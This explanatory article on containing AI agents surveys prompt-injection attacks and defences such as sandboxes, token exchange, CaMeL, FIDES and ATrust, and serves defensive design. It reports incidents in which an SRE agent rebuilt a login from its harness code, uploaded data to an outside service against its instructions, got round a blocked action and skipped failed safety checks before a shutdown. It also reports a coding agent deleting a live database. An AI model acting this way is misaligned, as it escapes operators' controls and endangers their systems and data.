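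A lower failure rate is also useful in itself, and it remains somewhat useful behind a boundary because the boundary may have flaws. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences between the users may explain part of the gap. Operators also get much of the improvement without redesigning anything, because each new model tends to resist attacks better than the last. In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attack attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, the attacks were developed against an older model, and the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, which is weaker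 evidence than 720 different attacks.

A low attack success rate is less reassuring when the attacker has many chances. Suppose an email containing a prompt injection succeeds against one inbox assistant in 1,000. The owner of a single inbox may reasonably accept that risk. But if a company has 1,000 such assistants that all receive the email, and their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one follows the injected instructions. That one failure exposes a single mailbox if each assistant can reach only its own user's mail, but it may expose all 1,000 if the assistants share an account that can read everyone's.

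## How is a boundary around a worker built?

Engineers decide most of a boundary before the worker starts. They choose what the worker can read, where it can connect and whose authority it can use, and ordinary software enforces those choices until the worker shuts down.

A company might want to automate payments to its suppliers. Invoices arrive by email, and someone has to compare each one with the purchase order and delivery notes in the company's ledger before paying it. A single agent could do this if it had access to the mailbox, ledger and bank account. But then anyone who can email the company could try to take over an agent that can move the company's money.

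### Dividing the powers

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Each capability is common and useful, so users can easily end up with all three by adding tools from different makers. Willison's example is a single GitHub connector that could read public issues written by strangers, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Vendors have usually fixed such vulnerabilities by blocking outside communication, but they can't do that for users who assemble their own set of tools.

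Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule with slightly broader categories. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent or another reliable check must be in place. Property C is broader than Willison's version because an agent can do damage without sending anything out, for example by deleting records.

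Satisfying the rule by removing B or C prevents leaks of private data, whatever the agent does, while removing A only makes an attack less likely. An agent without B has nothing secret to leak, and one without C cannot send out what it reads. To remove A, Meta suggests an email assistant that reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, but an attacker may take over a friend's account. An agent with B and C can also do harm by accident, as Replit's coding agent did when it deleted a live database. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

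An agent can also change properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses outside communication when it moves to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because whatever the agent read on the internet is still in its context.

With sub-agents, a designer can give the properties to different components. For the invoice job, the division might look like this:

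| Component | Can read | Can change | Can connect to | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail reader (language model) | One email and its attachments | Its own temporary folder | Nothing | A |
| Ledger reader (language model) | Purchase orders and delivery notes | Nothing | The ledger, for reading only | B |
| Payment tool (ordinary code) | Open orders and suppliers' registered bank accounts | Payments, within fixed limits | The ledger and the bank | B and C |

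Although each component has at most two of the three properties, the group has all three, and an attacker's text could still travel from one worker to the next. The orchestrator, here an ordinary program, therefore accepts only four values from the mail reader: a supplier number, an order number, an invoice number and an amount. It passes the supplier and order numbers to the ledger reader, which can answer only "delivered", "not delivered" or "unclear". A person handles every case except "delivered".

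The payment tool makes its own checks. It pays only the supplier's registered account, only against an open order, only up to the unpaid amount, and only once per invoice number. Suppose it also pays no more than €20,000 a day unless a person approves more. If both workers are hostile, they can make the company pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived, up to that limit. They cannot send money to a new account, because neither can change the register and the mail reader's answer has no field for bank details. The tool would also refuse the unrequested subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, unless someone had already opened an order for it.

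### Starting the worker

The mail reader needs somewhere to run code because it has to open attachments from strangers and may write a short script to extract a table from one. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so the company's boundary encloses the code that carries out the model's tool calls. The provider still receives the text of the email, so the company has to accept that or host a model itself.

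A worker's code depends on a kernel, the core of an operating system, to open files, make connections and start programs. In a process sandbox, the code uses the host machine's kernel, which blocks any request that the sandbox's rules forbid. A container gives the code its own view of files and processes but normally still uses the host's kernel. With gVisor, a separate program handles much of the kernel's work, so the container's code has less direct contact with the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a layer called the hypervisor separates it from the host.

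NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends full virtualisation where possible. Agents run arbitrary code by design, so an attacker can use that code to exploit a flaw in a shared kernel and take over the whole machine. NVIDIA considers gVisor better than an ordinary container but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. It adds that virtualisation overhead is often modest compared with the overhead of calling the model.

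Checks in the harness cannot replace this isolation. A harness can inspect a command before running it, but not the programs that the command then starts, so an attacker can use an approved tool to start a forbidden one. Operating system controls cover every program in the sandbox, however it started.

The harness also needs protection from the worker. Microsoft learned this with Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. In the original design, the harness ran on the same machine as the code the model wrote. During an early test that involved no attacker, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for reuse. Microsoft now runs the harness separately and puts the agent's tools in a small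 virtual machine, which communicates with the harness through a narrow interface.

### Files and folders

A new sandbox contains none of the user's files. The harness can provide some by mounting a folder, which makes it visible inside the sandbox under a chosen access mode. Anthropic's Cowork offers read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The mail reader gets the attachments folder read-only and an empty folder for temporary files. The no-deletion mode suits a worker that edits documents, though the worker may still be able to overwrite a file with nonsense.

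The system must check where a path leads, because a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside a permitted folder may lead outside it. Anthropic warns that the software has to follow the link before checking whether its destination is permitted. The three Claude Code flaws also came from steps done in the wrong order, since the program read project files before the user had granted trust.

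Some files need protection even inside a permitted folder. Many agents read configuration files that can contain commands, and the harness often runs those commands outside the sandbox. A worker that can edit such a file may be able to escape the sandbox the next time the harness loads it. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking all agent edits to these files, even those the user would approve. Users must make any changes themselves.

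### Connections

A worker's network access is usually default-deny, meaning that a proxy refuses every connection except those to destinations on an egress allowlist. The mail reader's list is empty, and the ledger reader's list contains only the ledger.

In another incident at Microsoft, the SRE agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It found a free online text-recognition service and uploaded the screenshot, which was a test image. A real one might have contained a customer's data. The agent's instructions prohibited such uploads, but the network allowed them. With a default-deny network, the agent can still attempt the upload, but the connection fails.

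Allowlists have gaps too, as the uploads through Cowork's proxy showed. NVIDIA also recommends restricting domain name system (DNS) lookups, which translate site names into network addresses, because a worker can hide data in the names it looks up.

Customers also have to check which setting is active. Microsoft's August 2026 account of the SRE agent describes its outbound traffic as blocked by default, but Microsoft's setup documentation lists an "Unrestricted" mode as the default. According to Microsoft's *Network Controls*, an agent in that mode can reach any internet address. Customers can instead route traffic through their own virtual network, but Microsoft notes that this applies only to traffic from the sandbox. The agent's built-in tools and some connectors use a separate route.

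### Borrowed authority

The ledger reader needs permission to use the ledger. If the harness put a password in the sandbox, any code there could copy it. Microsoft's rule is that "the sandbox can use credentials, but it can't possess them". A tool in the sandbox asks for a credential in the normal way and receives a meaningless handle. When the tool's request reaches the proxy, it checks the handle and replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so a stolen handle is of little use.

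Microsoft's product documentation is less consistent on this point. It calls credential theft "structurally impossible", but it describes two different designs. In one passage, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, while in another, the proxy attaches the token so that the tool never handles it. Only the second design keeps the token away from hostile code in the sandbox.

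Neither arrangement helps when the secret is part of the data. The SRE agent once found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is now testing a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them, but it can remove only the secrets it recognises.

The short-lived credential has to come from somewhere. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, and RFC 8693 extends it with a way to trade one token for another. Under the procedure that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out, the invoice system could obtain a token for the ledger reader as follows:

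1. The harness sends an authorization server the subject token, which represents the accounts clerk who started the job.
2. It adds an actor token, which represents the ledger reader, and names the service and the access it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens and its own policy.
4. If the request is acceptable, the server issues a new token for that service, with an expiry time.

The new token might contain:

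```
{
  "sub": "accounts-clerk",
  "act": { "sub": "ledger-reader-412" },
  "aud": "ledger",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796472060
}
```

The last line is the expiry time, which could be a minute after issue, as in one of the standard's examples. The token names both parties, so the ledger can record that the worker acted on the clerk's behalf. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. In impersonation, the token names only the clerk, so the ledger cannot show whether the clerk or the worker acted.

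The standard allows narrowing but leaves the decision to the server's policy, so a server with a lax policy could issue a token with all of the clerk's access. Requesting one token for several services is also risky, because the token carries every requested permission at every service. If the harness requested "read" and "write" for both the ledger and the mailbox when the worker only needed to read one and write to the other, the worker could read and write to both. Requesting a separate token for each service is safer.

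In longer chains of workers, a token can list earlier actors, but the standard tells the receiving service to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main contents. The ledger therefore cannot use a suspicious worker earlier in the chain as a reason to refuse a request. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for checking the whole chain, and their draft proposes some.

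Cancelling the clerk's token does not automatically cancel the worker's. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid elsewhere. If tokens expire after one minute, a leftover token works for at most that long, although a hijacked ledger reader could still read many orders in that time.

### Checking each call

The policy enforcement point applies these rules whenever a worker calls a tool. In simplified form:

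```
def handle(worker, call):
    job = jobs[worker]                      # set up before the worker starts
    rule = job.rules.get(call.tool)         # no rule means no access
    allowed = (
        rule is not None
        and now() < job.deadline
        and rule.accepts(call.arguments)
        and (not rule.needs_person or person_approves(call))
        and job.budget.reserve(rule.cost)   # calls, money, new workers
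    )
    log(worker, call, allowed)
    if not allowed:
        return "refused"
    token = exchange_token(job, rule.service, rule.scope, seconds=60)
    return rule.run(call.arguments, token)
```

The harness identifies the worker by its connection, because the worker could write any name in the call. If a check fails with an error, the call must not run. The harness has to check and reduce the budget in a single step, because two simultaneous calls could otherwise both spend the last euro. The call must stay unchanged between approval and execution, or the system could make a different payment from the one a person approved.

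The function checks every call afresh, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. NVIDIA warns against saving a user's approval for later calls. The user may have a good reason to allow a change to a sensitive file once, but a saved approval would let an attacker change the same file later.

This code protects only the route it controls. Microsoft found that the SRE agent could still perform a blocked action through a channel that bypassed the check. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the €20,000 cap belongs in the payment tool, where it applies to every request, whichever worker sends it and whichever route it takes.

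### Limits and removal

A worker can waste money without breaking any access rule, especially if it can start other workers. Suppose the orchestrator and every worker below it can start three workers each, down to four levels. One job can then create 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 workers. If each gets its own €5 allowance, the job can cost €600. If each worker's allowance instead comes out of its parent's, the job can't cost more than the orchestrator's original budget.

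Permissions can follow the same pattern. If R(w) is the set of things worker w may do, the harness should require R(child) ⊆ R(parent), meaning that a child has no permission its parent lacks. No worker in the tree can then have more permissions than the one at the top. Microsoft applies a similar rule to people who share an SRE agent. The agent must never widen a user's authority, though the system may narrow it. Without this rule, a junior employee could use the agent as a confused deputy to make changes reserved for administrators.

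When the mail reader finishes, the harness stops the reader's programs, deletes its sandbox and lets its permissions expire. Microsoft starts a fresh process for every tool call and ends it, along with anything it started, when the call finishes or times out. NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes collect passwords, code and files from earlier jobs, all of which an intruder could use. It recommends deleting the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it regularly, such as weekly.

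Deleting a sandbox does not delete what the agent has saved elsewhere. Azure SRE Agent keeps memory files across sessions and stores conversations until someone deletes them. In one incident, the agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent recalled an earlier shutdown that had been safe and shut the machine down anyway. Hostile text can persist in the same way. Anthropic expects attackers to target memory and other saved files because an agent reloads them each time it starts. The mail reader in the invoice job has no memory, so an attack in one email cannot affect how it reads the next.

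### Four working designs

Anthropic isolates agents differently in each of its three main products, partly because the products' users differ in how well they can supervise an agent.

| Design | Where the worker's code runs | User's role in approvals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | None for running code | Cannot reach files on the user's computer |
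| Claude Code | A process sandbox on the developer's computer | Approves exceptions, or leaves them to a classifier | Shares the computer's kernel and relies on good approvals |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Chooses which folders to mount | Slower to start and harder to monitor |
| Azure SRE Agent | A small virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud | Approves changes to live systems | Routine repairs wait for a person |

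Claude.ai has the smallest blast radius but is also the least able to work on a user's own projects. Claude Code needs the developer's files and command line. Its sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the project folder, and it blocks the network by default. The sandbox removed 84% of the permission prompts. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more. Interrupting works only if the user notices the agent going wrong, which becomes harder with several agents running at once.

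Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so it relies on a fixed boundary. The entire agent first ran inside a virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the part that runs the model outside the machine but kept running code inside it. It also moved out local MCP servers, the programs that connect the agent to other software on the computer. Some needed direct access to local databases. These servers now run like any other program the user installs, so the virtual machine no longer restricts them.

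Cowork isolates its agent in a virtual machine, which also hides the agent's activity from the endpoint detection software that many companies use to monitor their computers for signs of an attack. This software can detect that the virtual machine is running but not what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that must monitor all its computers may reasonably choose weaker isolation or run the agent elsewhere.

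Azure SRE Agent works on live systems, where even a perfectly isolated worker can cause an outage through a permitted action. Microsoft currently lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. This is safe but slow, since restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one. Microsoft is therefore building a guard outside the agent that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. Low-risk actions would then go ahead without a person's approval.

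### A language model as the judge

Such a guard may itself be a language model. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has language models make the main decision in NIST's architecture, whether to grant each request. It divides that decision among specialised agents, all running on the same Llama 3.1 model. Core agents check identity, certificates and threats, and any of them can veto a request. If none does, supporting agents check other things, such as the condition of the device.

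Each agent i reports a trust score sᵢ and its confidence cᵢ, both between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then computes a weighted average:

T = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ

The system grants access if T reaches a threshold, such as 0.85 for a classified network. Suppose three agents report full trust with confidence 0.95, and one supporting agent reports no trust with confidence 0.5. Then T = 2.85/3.35 ≈ 0.851, and the system grants access despite the objection.

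Roy and colleagues tested the design on 160 synthetic requests in a simulated military network. It decided 95% of them correctly, wrongly allowing 3 of the 80 bad requests and refusing 5 of the 80 good ones. In the timed examples, a decision took between 45 and 134 seconds. They also wrote the same policies as if-then rules, which made no errors and took less than a thousandth of a second.

The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because they covered every situation in the test. Roy and colleagues argue that language models can also respond to new threats, explain their decisions, and adapt without someone writing a new rule. Those would be advantages, but this test cannot show them because the fixed rules were perfect in it. The researchers also concede that their system may decide the same request differently another time.

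The paper argues that a single compromised agent could block access but never grant it alone. However, this protection can depend on one agent's veto. In one of the paper's examples, a drone uses a copied certificate, the certificate agent approves the request, and only the identity agent objects. If an attacker misled the identity agent, the veto would disappear. Since every agent runs on the same model, text that misleads one may well mislead the others.

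A judge that can grant access is part of the trusted computing base, like anything else that can make exceptions. If the judge is a language model, the boundary relies on the same kind of component it was meant to contain.

A model can still help if it can only refuse calls. If a call goes ahead only when both the fixed rules and the model allow it, a misled model may block useful work but cannot break any guarantee the rules provide. If the model can approve calls that the rules would otherwise stop or send to a person, safety depends on its judgement. Microsoft's planned guard would have this power over low-risk changes. OpenAI advises never relying on a review model alone to prevent effects that must not happen automatically.

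The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with narrow access, short-lived credentials and a central policy check on every request. It also suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy, which is sensible as long as that agent cannot overrule the fixed controls.

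## How can untrusted output be used safely?

In the invoice system, the mail reader may return only four values. The orchestrator needs them to make payments, so they have to leave the sandbox, even though the contents of the mail can influence them. A free-text summary would be even riskier, because systems tend to over-trust summaries from their own workers.

Designers can restrict what a sub-agent returns to formats too limited to carry an instruction. If a task needs richer output, they can keep the text away from any model that can act on it, and track where each value came from.

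### Answers too short to carry an instruction

Suppose a worker has to choose one of k options that the designer fixed in advance, and ordinary code rejects any other answer. The answer then carries at most log₂ k bits of information, which is one bit for a yes/no answer and about nine for a choice among 500 registered suppliers. A 200-character free-text reply using a 64-character alphabet can carry 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, which is more than enough for a command.

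If a worker can only answer "yes" or "no", its answer cannot carry an instruction to the orchestrator, no matter which worker is used or what it has read. A restricted format is therefore a hard boundary, but a single free-text field removes that boundary, however strict the other fields are.

The count of possible outcomes has to include everything the orchestrator can observe. If the worker can also fail to answer, a yes/no question has three outcomes and carries up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A series of n questions with k options each can carry n log₂ k bits. A worker that knows a 128-bit encryption key could therefore reveal all of it to someone who sees 128 of its yes/no answers.

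*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If a single agent reads every file, hostile instructions in one file can make it send other files to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate model without tools reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. Hostile instructions in a file can then only cause that file to be counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a real one.

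Restricting a worker's output to a few fixed options limits how much information it can pass on, but not how much damage a wrong choice can do. If "yes" releases a payment of €20,000, a wrong "yes" costs €20,000. The designer therefore has to check that the system can tolerate a wrong choice of any option.

### A planner that never reads the text

Many jobs need text back, such as a summary. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing such jobs between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads outside content and has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

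1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the result as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The privileged model handles references to text it never reads, so instructions in an email can't reach it. The one exception Willison allows is an answer from a fixed set of categories, which the privileged model may see after the controller checks that it belongs to the set.

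Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets text through undoes the protection. The user also still sees the summary, which could persuade them to paste private data into a hostile website or contain a link or image whose URL leaks the data.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. If an attacker has tampered with them, that address may be the attacker's. The privileged model, which never sees the address, would then take the actions the user requested but send the document to the attacker.

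### One request through CaMeL

Google DeepMind's answer was CaMeL (2025), short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models but has the planner write a complete program in restricted Python before anything reads outside data. The planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. An interpreter then runs the program and attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. A policy written in ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call.

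Suppose the user writes, "Remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting. His address is in my last email." The planner might produce this program:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email,
                          returns=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="See you at the meeting tomorrow.")
```

As the program runs, the interpreter keeps these labels:

| Value | Where it came from | Trusted? |
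|---|---|---|
| The text of the reminder | The user's request, through the planner | Yes |
| `email` | Whoever sent the last email | No |
| `address` | `email`, through the quarantined model | No |

The address is untrusted because the interpreter derived it from an untrusted email. The policy for sending email might be:

```
def may_send(to, body):
    if not is_trusted(to):
        return "ask the user"
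    if not may_read(to, body):
        return "refuse"
    return "allow"
```

The interpreter therefore pauses before the last line and shows the user the address. If the email contained an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction would have no effect, because the program has no line that forwards anything. If the email gave a false address for Bob, the policy would block the call until the user had looked at the address.

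A legitimate email triggers the same pause, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. A policy can let known addresses through without asking, but someone has to write and maintain such rules. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds access policies hard to get right and is nervous about leaving them to users. If approval requests come too often, users will start approving everything, as they did with Claude Code's permission prompts.

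The design also helps with privacy. The provider of the planning model sees the request but none of the user's data, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel software. Testers plant hostile instructions in the data the tools return and count how often the agent carries them out. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) and *Kairos* (2026) ran the benchmark with and without CaMeL while testing their own defences.

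| Test | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Lu, GPT-4o | 46.7% | 0% | 70.9% | 33.9% |
| Zhang and Lu, Kimi-K2.5 | 8.3% | 0% | 90.1% | 43.5% |
| *Kairos*, one of three agents | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |

The task figures are for runs without an attack. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but more than halved the number of tasks the agent completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks. All these figures come from developers of competing defences, who had little reason to get the best performance from CaMeL.

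*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, reports that CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 others, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL's policies blocked the remaining 26, although no attack was present.

Programs fail partly because the planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and adapt, but CaMeL's planner must know the format in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add full descriptions of every tool's output to get reasonable results. Stronger models are better at planning without seeing the data. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without any policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and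 Claude Fable 5.

Better planning does less to prevent policy violations. A planner can avoid using outside data needlessly, but if Bob's address is only in the email, even the best program will violate the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policies halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed in tests.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

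CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs, which avoids some wasted work. CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, so a program that needs approval for its last step may run for an hour before the policy blocks it. CaMeLoT maps all the paths the program could take and checks them against rules about the order of steps, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network before someone has approved it". If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planner, which tries again. In a security-team scenario, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen seven rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

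### When protected agents talk to each other

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running it on every agent in a group doesn't make the group safe.

In one example, a system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the planted text as data, so neither changed its program. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into the notification agent's assignment. A worker agent treats its assignment as the user's request, so the notification agent's planner read the instruction and added a line to its program that emailed the data out.

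Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for untrusted text becoming trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that in any tree of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, some user request will let outside text reach a planner, provided the agents can pass results along as they normally do.

In their repaired version, multi-CaMeL, an assignment has two parts:

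```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The worker's planner reads only the message. The interpreter blocks the call if any part of the message depends on a tool's output. Values sent as variables keep their labels.

In tests that split AgentDojo's tools among several workers, five models each faced 949 attacks. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On the maintenance benchmark, the repair reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

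GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without a defence, so CaMeL would not have made it any safer on this test. But the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target, unlike those of the automated attacker Shade.

### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data came from, but its planner chooses one step at a time and doesn't have to write the whole program in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two taint labels for each piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines x and y, only people who may read both can read the result:

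readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

Once an ordinary agent reads a stranger's email, labels mark everything in its context as influenced by the stranger, and a strict policy would then refuse every important action for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted values with references before the planner sees them, and leaves trusted values visible.

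Sometimes the planner has to know something about the hidden text. Suppose the user says, "Check my last three emails, and if one asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no and show the planner only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar by reference. The answer is still untrusted, but FIDES also labels it as a single bit, and a policy may allow an untrusted bit where it would block untrusted text. A stranger can then put a false meeting in the calendar but can't make the planner do anything else.

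Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without the single-bit exception, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent with no policies and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off. No attack truly succeeded once the policies were on. However, the researchers had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a real company has to work out which fields a stranger can write to.

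Averaged over the four kinds of software, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with policies, so hiding text behind references recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

All this depends on labels following the data everywhere, which is hard to get right. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when a secret determines whether the program runs a line that changes a variable. If the program skips the line, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value now reveals the secret. They also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and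 repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it inherits the first flaw.

FIDES leaves some of these routes open by design, because closing them would block too much ordinary work. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor reviewing a run can't tell whether a small value that got through was a harmless exception or a leak.

An alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on and every exception is a visible command. A proof checked in Lean shows that changing data an observer isn't allowed to see can't change what the observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof also covers programs that a model writes while running. An agent built this way resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with CaMeL's policies turned off.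 The two successful attacks don't contradict the proof, which covers how labels spread but not whether the policies forbid every harmful call.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

CaMeL and FIDES are meant for general-purpose assistants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that such assistants can be made reliably safe with current language models, and recommend building agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They describe six design patterns, each of which still leaves an attacker something to influence.

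| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Lead to a wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misjudged |
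| Dual model | The planner handles references to text it never reads | Change the values behind the references |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's words once they have become, say, a database query | Influence the query, but not the reply |

The last pattern protects against hostile users. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the system turns the request into a search for current offers and deletes the customer's message before the model writes the reply.

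An action selector is enough for a customer service agent that only has to send people to the right settings page. These patterns have little downside for such jobs because they remove freedom the agent doesn't need.

### Letting a model decide what to admit

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as a website's steps for making a booking. AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 longer tasks in shopping, daily life and software projects, includes many such tasks. In Zhang and Lu's tests without an attack, the CaMeL defence completed none of the tasks with any of five models. Kimi-K2.5 completed 72% without a defence.

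Zhang and Lu's own system, ATrust (November 2026), tries to avoid this by admitting outside information gradually. At first it trusts only the user's request. Each time a tool returns text, a small language model splits it into passages and uses the trusted information to mark each as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust condenses the related passages and adds them to the trusted information, which also guides the agent's next step. The small model discards advertisements and hostile commands alike because they are unrelated to the task, without checking whether they are malicious.

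ATrust cut the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 37.8% to 4.4% with GPT-4o. When there was no attack, the agent completed 63% of tasks with ATrust and 53% without a defence. ATrust used only 9% to 16% more tokens.

The protection depends on the small model's judgement, which Zhang and Lu had to train specially. When they replaced it with two much larger general-purpose models, the attack success rate on AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, rose from 3.6% to 23.7% with one and 35.1% with the other. Attackers can also try to mislead the small model. Adding a sentence to the attacks that described the information as trustworthy and useful raised the success rate against the trained version from 3.6% to 12.1%.

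ATrust is a soft boundary because some possible text will cause the small model to admit it, and that text then influences what else the model admits. Relevance is also a poor test for some attacks. The reminder task needs an address for Bob, so a model that judges relevance is likely to admit a false one.

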